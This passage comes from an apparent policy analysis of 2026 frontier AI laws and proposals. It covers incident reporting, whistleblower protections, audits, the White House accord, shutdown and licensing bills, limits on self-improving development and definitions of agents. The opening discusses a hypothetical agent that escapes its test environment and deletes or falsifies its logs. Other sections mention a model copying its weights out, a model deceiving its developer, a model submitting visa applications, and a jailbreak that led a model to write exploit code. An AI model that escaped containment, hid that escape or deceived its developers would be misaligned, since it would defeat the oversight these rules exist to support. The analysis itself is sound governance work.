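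If the laboratory had instead designed the test to see whether the agent would escape and hide the escape, the deception clause would not apply, even if the agent behaved in the same way. The exception is sensible because without it developers would have a reason not to run such tests. However, a company could be tempted to claim later that an ordinary test was a test of deception, so a dated test plan would be useful evidence.

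Under the federal draft, the laboratory would have to report the escape whether or not the agent had deleted the logs. If the agent had stayed inside the environment and only falsified its logs, the laboratory might have to report to California but would have nothing to report to CAISI. The July text of the FRONTIER Act avoids both gaps.

In Europe, the AI Act defines a serious incident as one involving death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying its own weights out of the company. An AI agent's visit to a public forum would probably not qualify. A first report is due within two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach,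 ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

### Employees who speak up

Some failures go unreported because managers decide they don't qualify as incidents or don't want to know about them. California therefore protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a superior that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53.

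If such an employee sues over a dismissal, she must first show that her disclosure probably contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and normally share the disclosures with officers and directors every quarter.

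An engineer who maintains the data center and sees colleagues skip a safety test falls outside this group. California's general whistleblower law still covers her if she reports a breach of the law, but she has less protection if she reports a serious danger that no rule forbids.

The federal draft would protect all employees and independent contractors of AI companies, but only for reporting violations of federal AI law. The remedies are reinstatement, double back pay with interest, damages and legal costs. A researcher on $300,000 a year who won her case 18 months after being fired would receive $900,000 in back pay before interest. The best rule would protect everyone the federal draft covers when they report any of the concerns on California's wider list.

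Illinois has protections similar to California's, including the notice to staff and the anonymous channel. New York's act has none, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and it doesn't require outside audits either.

### Licensed auditors and the Illinois alternative

Under the federal draft, CAISI would license outside auditors, called independent verification organizations, and could revoke a license if an auditor lacked independence, used obsolete methods or broke the rules. Each large frontier developer would have to retain a licensed auditor within a year of enactment and undergo an audit every six months after that.

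The auditor would check whether the laboratory followed its own framework, for example by restricting access to a model that passed its 40 percent threshold. The auditor would also assess whether the framework achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", a term the draft defines. An auditor could therefore find that the laboratory had kept every promise but that the 40 percent threshold was far too high.

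Auditors would have access to unredacted documents and any other information they reasonably need. A developer could impose reasonable security rules. For example, it might let auditors read sensitive files only on a company computer. It presumably could not refuse access to test results just because they were embarrassing.

The auditor would send its report to CAISI, and state attorneys general could opt to receive copies. The report would have to describe what the auditor examined, the methods and limits of that examination, and any material weakness. If an audited model later turned out to have unexpected abilities, the auditor might have to file a supplement. CAISI's director could also order an extra audit, for instance after a critical safety incident. An auditor that found violations could refer them to the US attorney general or to state attorneys general who had opted in.

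The weak point is that the developer would choose its own auditor, and an auditor with perhaps five possible clients has a strong reason not to lose one. Licensing works against this, because an auditor that lost its license would lose all its clients. But the draft also makes auditors immune from claims for losses caused by a model they have audited, which removes one of the usual penalties for careless work. Sponsors could argue that nobody would insure an auditor against a billion-dollar catastrophe, which is a fair defense of immunity for ordinary mistakes but a weaker one for gross negligence.

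CAISI would need staff to supervise all this. The draft authorizes $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for all the center's tasks and lets it charge fees to auditors and large developers. Congress would still have to provide the authorized money in a later budget.

Illinois will probably require audits before any federal law does. Tam reports that from 2028, large frontier developers there must have their compliance independently audited every year. But the state doesn't license auditors, so it can't revoke an auditor's license for poor work. A compliance audit also checks only whether a company follows its own framework. In the example above, the auditor would confirm that the laboratory applied its 40 percent threshold but would have no duty to ask whether the threshold made sense.

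Virginia enacted a law this year that orders a study of verification organizations. Earlier versions of the bill would have licensed them.

### The duties side by side

New York's March 2026 amendment to the RAISE Act, which the New York State Senate publishes, repealed and replaced the original article. Governor Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Descriptions of the original bill give higher fines than the act now sets.

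| Duty | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Great American AI Act draft | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public | Public | Public | Public | To the AI Office; public summary where needed |
| Report with each model | Public | Public | Public | Public | To the AI Office; public summary where needed |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of incident |
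| Must an incident cause harm? | Yes, except for deception | As in California | As in California | No | Usually; a serious cybersecurity breach can suffice |
| Does deceiving the developer count? | Yes, if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | As in California | As in California | No | Not by itself |
| Whistleblower protection | Safety staff | None in the act | Similar to California | All employees and contractors | Companies promise not to retaliate |
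| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Yearly from 2028 | Every six months, by a licensed auditor | Outside evaluators test models, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation per day | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Signing the Code is voluntary, so the European fine is for breaking the AI Act itself. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

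A fine of $1 million is about what the large laboratory earns in 26 minutes. The maximum European fine would be $600 million. For a single long delay, the federal draft seems likely to be harsher than the state laws. A framework published 30 days late could cost $30 million under the draft, but only $1 million in California if a court treated the delay as one violation. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that the draft may be milder, because the state laws do not clearly limit a continuing violation to one fine a day. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask a court for an injunction under the draft.

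The fines in California and New York apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up with a frontier model and $60 million in revenue must also report incidents in both states, but these provisions don't allow a penalty if it fails to. If the legislators wanted to spare small companies from ruinous fines, they could have set a lower maximum and kept the duty enforceable.

### The White House accord

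While Congress debated audits, the White House got six companies to promise them in a two-page document. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. Trump posted it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but its own title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Yeni Şafak, *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*). News reports use both names for the agreement.

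The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the companies' promise of four layers of control. The first is internal monitoring of what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use, including checks that they don't hack into other systems. Second, an internal team makes sure the monitoring works. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether it works. Fourth, an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

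The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The article also reports that Trump told reporters the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law later.

The four layers don't include reports to the government, but the administration soon asked for those too. In mid-October Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told laboratories to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). A State Department spokesman said that a model Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications, which prompted the task force's first action, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). California's definition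 would not have covered the applications unless they led to injury or major damage, or the model had deceived Anthropic. This suggests that officials also want reports of harmless incidents.

The deadline for hiring auditors comes from a 3 December meeting between the task force and the six companies, not from the accord itself. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a process for their internal controls by 31 December 2026. They also committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will "aim to" have the board committee meet by that date. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the dates as official deadlines for a nonbinding accord, so a company that misses one breaks a promise to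 the White House but does not violate a statute.

Unlike the auditors in the federal draft, these auditors need no license, and under the accord they report to a committee of the company's board instead of CAISI. They assess whether controls are "operating as intended", so they judge the company against its own intentions, much as auditors do in an Illinois compliance audit. A company might keep the same firm for its first Illinois audit in 2028, if the firm meets that state's test of independence.

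Still, the companies will have auditors at least a year before Illinois requires them, and the auditors will gain experience that could inform a later law. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the framework in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation but says it leaves questions about frontier governance unanswered. The promises may also have some legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, so a company that announced an independent audit and never held one could face a case.

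### Whether disclosure is enough

Supporters of disclosure argue that so little is known about these risks that a government setting a passing score for biological tests today would probably choose the wrong test. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes California's approach as starting with structured transparency, to build the evidence for later regulation without halting development of a valuable technology. Published frameworks also let journalists, insurers and legislators compare companies and ask, for example, why one laboratory sets its threshold at 80 percent when another sets it at 40.

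Under SB 53, a large developer can also be fined for failing to follow the safety framework it publishes. Before the law, a company that dropped a published safety promise risked only bad press. California's legislature noted that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all reported consistently or in enough detail.

One problem is that each company writes the promise it will be held to. Suppose one developer promises not to release any model that scores above 40 percent on the virus test without restricting access, and a second promises only to "consider appropriate safeguards". Both then give unrestricted access to a model that scores 60 percent. The first can be fined, but the second has complied if it considered safeguards and decided against them. The law therefore penalizes the developer that made the more specific promise, which gives companies a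 reason to write vague ones.

A company can also weaken the commitments in its framework. It has 30 days to publish a change, so it could loosen a threshold, release a model the next week and explain the new threshold afterwards. The release report would have to summarize the risk assessment, so an attentive reader might notice the change, but the model would already be in use.

Compliance audits and the White House accord don't solve this problem, because an auditor can truthfully certify that the second developer followed its empty framework. The federal draft would have auditors judge the framework itself against a legal standard of acceptable mitigation. Formally, the company would no longer have the final say on whether its framework is adequate. But auditors would often lack reliable tests, and an honest one might report only that there was too little evidence to decide. CAISI would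 still learn more from that than from a certificate of compliance. If the auditor found the safeguards plainly inadequate, it could tell CAISI and refer any violation to an attorney general, but it could not block the model's release.

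## Approval before release, orders to stop, and bans

An auditor can report that a frontier model is dangerous, but stopping the model requires separate authority. Tam notes that the proposals in Congress for suspending or shutting down dangerous systems have yet to become law. They range from voluntary tests to prison sentences for building a prohibited kind of model. Their effect depends largely on who makes the decision, on what evidence, and whether the model stays available while the company and the government dispute it.

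### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The federal government has already stopped a frontier model once, using a power Congress created for other purposes. In June 2026, shortly after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, researchers at Amazon got past one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says they simply asked the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. The model identified vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit them. According to the South African news site TechCentral, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed both models under export controls days after the launch.

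Export controls let the government require a license before a company supplies listed goods or technology to foreigners. Lutnick applied them to models that customers use over the internet. TechCentral describes this as stretching a regime built for physical goods. Anthropic disabled both models worldwide overnight. It disputed how serious the flaw was, showing that rivals' less capable models could do the same things. Two weeks later it restored access after a negotiation that it said had no rules, protocol or playbook.

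One cabinet member had therefore made the decision on the evidence of a single failed safeguard. Anthropic had little prospect of a quick appeal, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute in this field, exempts decisions made under it from most of the court review that government agencies usually face. The R Street Institute, a think tank, warned that the government could now use such an order against any laboratory that became inconvenient.

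The episode is a good argument for a statute, even if the government was right to act. Under a statute, a company would know the standard in advance and could appeal, and officials who found a real danger could act without treating an online service as an export. But a new statute would not automatically end the Commerce Department's power to use export controls this way, so Congress would also have to say whether the department keeps it.

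### Voluntary testing

Before the suspension, the administration relied on voluntary tests. On 5 May, CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI standards center, announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) calls the agreements a striking turn for a government that had promised light-touch regulation.

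On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to submit frontier models up to 30 days before release. A leaked earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days. The review concentrates on advanced cyber capabilities, according to *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* (Burg and Worcester, 2026). One commentator in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a roundup on LessWrong, asks what the intelligence agencies could do in 30 days to make a model safer.

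A company that declines to participate breaks no rule, and there is no decision for either side to appeal. The White House said that overseeing all new models would chill free speech and innovation. The law firm Haug Partners says the President may lack the power to compel participation without a new law. It also thinks 30 days may be too long for companies racing each other and too short for adequate testing.

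Companies still have reasons to cooperate. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* notes that a developer that refused a test could face criticism if its model later harmed national security. The Fable 5 suspension also showed companies that the Commerce Department has other powers it can use. These pressures may be why Hashim and colleagues describe approval before release as the administration's approach in practice, although the order rejects licensing.

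The Institute for Security and Technology criticizes OpenAI's federal blueprint for making tests mandatory but leaving the release decision to developers. Under the blueprint, CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. For example, if CAISI could test two models a month and developers submitted three, 12 of the 36 models submitted in a year would reach the public without a completed test.

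### Anthropic's draft and the court order

Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, would let the government block a model only if it persuaded a federal judge. The Commerce Department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, as Stanciuc reports.

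Much depends on the meaning of "imminent". Suppose an evaluator finds on 1 March that the large laboratory's new model can guide a biology student through making a dangerous virus. The laboratory plans to release the model on 15 March. An outbreak could kill far more than 50 people, but the evaluator knows of nobody who intends to start one. The laboratory's lawyers could argue that the danger is foreseeable but not imminent, and by the time Commerce could name a suspect, the model would have been in use for months.

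The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the outside evaluators. Courts normally give an agency's findings of fact some weight and ask whether they were reasonable, but here the judge would weigh the biological evidence independently. According to Hashim, the judge would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't also require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. A judge would almost certainly consider that harm anyway, because it is the subject of the case, but the one-sided requirement gives the developer an extra argument.

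The draft would also bar every other agency and official from suspending a model, and bar state legislatures and courts from suspending one because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concludes that the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. Critics also objected that Commerce could never set a standard for a safe model, and that the outside evaluators could certify themselves.

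Hashim sees the draft as a company's attempt to protect itself after the executive branch targeted it. The Fable 5 suspension would almost certainly have failed the draft's test, because one jailbreak by friendly researchers fell far short of an imminent billion-dollar attack. Anthropic has a fair point that a judge is harder to pressure than a cabinet secretary, but its draft goes further than that requires. Congress could keep the judge and drop the word "imminent". It could also let Commerce issue an order that expires after two weeks unless a judge confirms it. Hashim does praise the draft's provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research.

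Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other problems. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a much stronger law, with independent safety tests and government authority to block models that fail them. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI agreed with many of Amodei's ideas but noted that the leaked draft, the only federal bill Anthropic had promoted, contained none of them. Common Dreams reports that he wants someone to write Amodei's proposals into a bill so that Anthropic has to support or oppose it publicly.

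### Orders from an official

An official can act faster than a court, and the company then has to sue to challenge the order. During a 60-day case, the model would normally stay in use under Anthropic's draft, whereas an official's order would normally keep it out of use. This difference could be decisive for a model with published weights, because a later court victory for the government would not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

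Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could issue a provisional order after only a preliminary determination, according to the section-by-section summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes this version as a visibility bill with a strong enforcement power added.

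In the virus example, the Secretary would face the same argument over the word "imminent", but could stop the release on 15 March and argue afterwards. The July bill's text before the U.S. House of Representatives also contains a second, lower standard, under which mitigation of catastrophic risk is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh that risk. The emergency power would not cover a model that failed this comparison without presenting an imminent danger.

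Trahan's revision seems likely to narrow this gap. Hashim and colleagues count it among three current bills that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They consider it the least prescriptive of the three because it contains no binding federal safety standards. Without such standards, officials would have to explain in each case why a model is too dangerous, and companies could not know beforehand how safe a model must be.

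The AI Kill Switch Act would give the power to the Department of Homeland Security instead. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July. A company would have to keep the ability to shut its systems down and would have 15 days to report a covered incident. After consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence agencies, Homeland Security could order the company to slow the system down or switch it off. A company that defied an emergency order would face fines of up to $20 million a day. The large laboratory takes in about $55 million a day, so it could pay the maximum fine and keep most of its revenue.

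The bill's coverage is its weaker part. It applies only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and it covers an operator that offers such a system to others only if the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Read literally, the revenue condition would exempt a new model during its first months on sale, when its faults are least known. Broadband Breakfast also reports that the bill excludes incidents during structured tests, so it might not have covered the Hugging Face breach.

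In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from Rep. Lieu's office, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that cars can go fast because they have brakes. Customers may trust agents more if somebody can stop them. But the comparison fits a company's own shutdown controls better than a government order, since a driver decides when to brake.

In September, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were also negotiating a bill that would let the government block model releases. Companies would be able to challenge a decision in federal court. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the senators had not settled how much power the government should hold or who should run the tests, and had not published a text.

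On 18 November, Governor Newsom released recommendations that would let California order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The legislature would still have to write them into law.

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can already ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. It can fine a company that refuses, and the company can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

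### Permission before release

Under a licensing rule, a company cannot release a model without approval. The company has to show that the model is safe enough, so gaps in the evidence count against release. In the virus example, the laboratory could not release its model on 15 March without approval, even if nobody could prove an imminent danger.

According to Hashim and colleagues, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would bar the release of an advanced model until a regulator in the Commerce Department approved it, relying on tests by independent verification organizations. Schiff has argued that voluntary promises cannot hold because a company that spends more time on safety falls behind the others. In a speech on 8 October, he called this "too much of a collective action problem," according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*.

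Under Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer's draft SAFE AI Act, federal evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models both before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office describes a separate emergency power for serious and immediate danger, and promises due process. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That would presumably help Hugging Face recover its losses from OpenAI after an attack like the one in July.

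The SAFE AI Act's emergency power would start almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start 18 months after enactment. If the President signed the bill on 1 July 2027, companies would not have to meet most of them until January 2029. If training compute kept growing as fast as it did until 2024, the largest models would by then use about ten times as much as on the day he signed. Some delay is unavoidable because the government has to write standards and hire evaluators. Congress could still shorten it by requiring companies to admit evaluators at once and adding the standards later.

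In July, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a private standards body to regulate AI. According to TechCentral, it would be modelled on Finra, the industry-funded organization that polices Wall Street under government oversight. AI companies would pay for it, and most of its board members would be independent technical experts. It would test models for cyber, biological and "deception" risks. At first, companies would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt.

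The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed Hassabis's proposal within a day, but its reliance on industry money is an obvious weakness. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, recalls that rating agencies gave top grades to bad mortgage securities before the financial crisis while the banks selling them paid the fees. Hassabis's design is somewhat safer because a laboratory that disliked its result could not go to a rival body. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that voluntary compliance produces only "a suggestion, not a standard". He says comparable international bodies worked because members faced real consequences for ignoring them.

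Rep. Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has proposed licensing AI companies themselves. Under her National AI Charter Act, still an outline without bill text, Congress would have to approve the charter of any AI company worth $1 billion or more. A new federal authority would charter smaller companies, and all charters would need reapproval every ten years. High-risk systems would also need approval before release, after tests in isolated government facilities. Federal inspectors could directly order a shutdown. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, endorsed the framework and compared AI companies to banks, drug makers and nuclear operators.

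Jayapal's outline doesn't define "AI company", as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) points out. This omission matters more than it would in a disclosure bill because a chartered company could not own both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on, or own a retail business. Amazon sells groceries, rents out computing power and develops its own Nova models. It would have to break itself up if the whole group counted as an AI company, but much less might change if only the unit that develops Nova did. A translation service worth $2 billion could also need an act of Congress to stay open, even if its models posed no threat to anyone.

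| Proposal | Who decides | What it takes to stop a model | While the two sides argue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order of June 2026 | The developer | No power to stop it | The model can be released |
| Anthropic's October draft | A federal judge | Commerce proves an imminent risk above the thresholds | The model normally stays available |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Commerce Secretary | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, or a preliminary one for a provisional order | The model normally stops |
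| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | A covered incident, then consultation with other agencies | The model normally stops |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Commerce Secretary | The model misses federal standards or seems unacceptably dangerous | The model is held back |
| MONITOR Act | Regulator in the Commerce Department | The developer fails to win approval | The model is held back |
| Hassabis's plan, final stage | Industry-funded standards body | The model fails the body's tests | The model stays off the US market |

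The case for licensing is strongest when a mistake cannot be undone, as with published weights. It is weaker for a model on the developer's own servers, because an official with adequate emergency powers could still order it switched off a week after release. A release license also does not restrict internal use. Under MONITOR, the laboratory could presumably keep using the model with the virus knowledge internally while it waited for approval.

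Licensing also depends heavily on the size of the agency. If regulators can test two models a month and developers submit three, twelve models will be waiting after a year, enough for six months of testing. Developers would push for quick approvals, and the agency would have to choose between letting the queue grow and testing carelessly. Google alone released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The agency could reduce the problem by licensing a family of models together and testing only the changes between them.

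Opponents also worry about who would control the agency. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, says Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never addresses how to align the officials who could switch it off. He also expects large companies to use their many lawyers to write the rules and shut out competitors. The Fable 5 suspension is a reason to take the worry about officials seriously. Published standards, written reasons and a fast appeal would reduce the risk of political misuse. Leaving the shutdown power out of a bill would not eliminate it, since Commerce has already used export controls. Limiting the license to models near the frontier would better protect competitors, because few start-ups can afford to train such models.

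### Limits on the pace of development

Several proposals try to slow development itself, because a model that passes every test for release can still help its developer build a more dangerous successor within weeks. The mildest, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would only have CAISI monitor how far AI systems research and develop later models on their own. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presents the bill as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to help develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would add disclosure and audit requirements for automated AI development.

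The SAFE AI Act draft goes much further and would allow CAISI to make companies set and respect limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require specified levels of meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as, in effect, a power to ban fully automated AI research. Limits on inputs would be easier to enforce than limits on capabilities, because there is no accepted scale on which a regulator can call one model twice as capable as another. To limit inputs, CAISI could, for instance, allow a company to use at most three times as much compute for its largest training run as it used the year before, and check the figure against the number of chips.

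Amodei proposes making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successors, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. He would also require companies to assess risks before training or internal use, give evaluators the same access as employees, and meet safety thresholds before going further.

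Anthropic now imposes a 14-day wait on its own frontier models, except for safety work. It has postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It has also delayed internal use of one advanced model and plans to move another 100 employees into alignment, security and safeguards, according to Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate*.

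Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI calls the proposed waiting periods "too fast", and simple arithmetic supports him. If training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow about four generations of models a year and a 60-day wait about six. If each generation doubled a laboratory's research productivity, productivity would rise 16-fold in a year under the longer wait and 64-fold under the shorter one. Training takes months, so the actual figures would be lower, but the wait does not limit how large each step can be. The wait would mainly help by giving people two or three months to study a model before it changes the next one, and by letting an agency extend the period if they found something alarming.

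A company that delays a release on its own loses ground to competitors. Amodei calls even six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A law could make every laboratory in the country wait equally, so none would fall behind the others. But it would not bind Chinese developers, so each 90-day wait could noticeably shrink the American lead.

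### The coding agent and the training pipeline

Rules against recursive self-improvement need to define it. California's recommendations describe a model that can design its own successor without human input, and would let the state cap this. According to *Civilizational extinction risk* (Stan, 2026), Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, is planning a Human Control Over AI Act that would ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist. Lorica doubts that anyone could tell what such a ban prohibits. He asks whether it would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, the software that feeds data to a model and adjusts its parameters.

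Suppose an engineer at the large laboratory asks an agent why the pipeline is slow. The agent rewrites the part that loads text, and the engineer reads and approves the change. The next training run finishes 10 percent sooner. A week later, the agent tries 500 versions of the pipeline overnight and presents the best five, which the engineer approves in ten minutes. By the following month, the agent also chooses what to try, and its changes take effect unless somebody objects.

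A ban on using AI to develop more capable models would cover the first of these changes. It would also cover much of the industry's daily work, since Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems. A ban on development without human input might not cover even the last arrangement, because a person gave the original instruction and could still object. A company could comply with that ban by having an employee approve each step without reviewing it.

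Lorica distinguishes a single, limited improvement from an improvement to the process that produces further improvements. The distinction captures what people fear, but it doesn't settle how to classify faster loading, which is a small, limited change that also speeds up every later experiment.

Regulators could enforce a narrower rule. The SAFE AI Act's language on human oversight would let CAISI require, for example, that a named employee approve the start of every training run above 10^25 operations after reading an assessment that the agent did not write. An evaluator inside the company could check the approval and the assessment. Amodei's waiting period also avoids much of the problem, because it depends on which model does the work. An agent running on a model that finished training 20 days ago would be barred from working on the pipeline, while one running on last year's model would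 be allowed to. Server logs would record which model the engineer used.

Even these rules leave room for dispute over whether the new model "advances the frontier" and what counts as exempt safety work. For example, the agent might repair a fault that was spoiling the safety tests and, with the same repair, make training faster. A regulator can resolve such disputes with guidance and fines, but disputes like these are a poor basis for sending someone to prison. A vague definition would therefore do more damage in Khanna's ban than in a waiting period.

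### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The strongest proposal in Congress is the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar introduced in September. It would permanently ban anyone in the United States from developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing artificial superintelligence. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says the term generally means a theoretical system that outperforms humans at most intellectual tasks. The bill's definition also covers any system that can plan and take steps that could wipe out humanity or end human control.

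The bill would also temporarily halt work on advanced models that meet certain technical criteria, until regulators had set safety rules. A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would then authorize companies to develop such models and approve each model before deployment. It could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. Certain company decision-makers, and individuals outside companies, could go to prison for up to 20 years for reckless violations. Companies could lose their authorization and forfeit intellectual property and other assets.

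TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that regulators would have to decide when improvements across enough abilities become unacceptable. The department might, for example, choose 1,000 intellectual tasks and compare a model with experienced professionals at each. If the threshold were 500, developing a model that beat the professionals at 490 tasks would be legal, while developing one that beat them at 510 would be a crime. The result would depend on which tasks and professionals the department chose. Developers would also learn a model's score only after training it, although the bill prohibits the development itself.

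The part of the definition about destroying humanity comes closer to the actual danger, but a prosecutor would have to prove an ability that nobody can safely demonstrate. American courts can refuse to enforce a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids. The temporary halt is more likely to be enforced, because a company can tell in advance whether its model meets a technical requirement such as a compute threshold. In practice, the bill would mostly impose a halt followed by licensing, and the permanent ban would set a somewhat unclear upper limit.

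Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, make the most serious argument for going beyond licensing. They say scientists and regulators can't reliably determine what dangers a model will pose. If so, licensing individual models gives companies official approval without making the models safe. A halt works even when tests are unreliable, because it doesn't require anyone to measure a particular model's danger. Sanders makes the same point by saying that a driver racing towards a cliff should brake instead of easing off the gas.

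Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. The argument about rivals is strongest against a halt in one country. If Chinese laboratories are six to twelve months behind, a one-year American halt without an international agreement could give them the lead. The Sanders and Casar bill calls for such agreements but can't make other governments sign them. Some Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, which anyone can copy.

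Supporters can answer that building superintelligence first is worth little if nobody can control it. That answer is convincing only if superintelligence would probably escape control no matter who built it, which Amodei disputes. Both sides would let a government hold back a model until its developer had shown it was safe. They differ mainly on whether any evidence should ever be enough to approve a superintelligent one. Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January.

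## What counts as an autonomous agent

Every rule described so far applies to a model or to the company that trained it. A rule for agents needs a different coverage test, because the same model can summarize memos in one office and pay suppliers in another. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) compared eleven laws, guides and frameworks and found no widely adopted, binding definition of agentic AI in any major treaty or statute. Most existing definitions come from press releases, business guidance and academic papers and were not written to withstand a legal challenge, so legislators have little to borrow from.

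### Four definitions

Senator Warner's office released his draft AI AGENT Act on 29 June. The announcement, *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market for Secure Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), describes an agent as a system that senses its surroundings, makes decisions and acts "autonomously or according to preestablished rules" toward a defined goal. The phrase "or according to preestablished rules" extends this description to ordinary software, which "autonomously" alone would exclude. Even a thermostat would fit, because it measures the temperature and decides whether to turn on the boiler, with the defined goal of keeping a room at 20 degrees.

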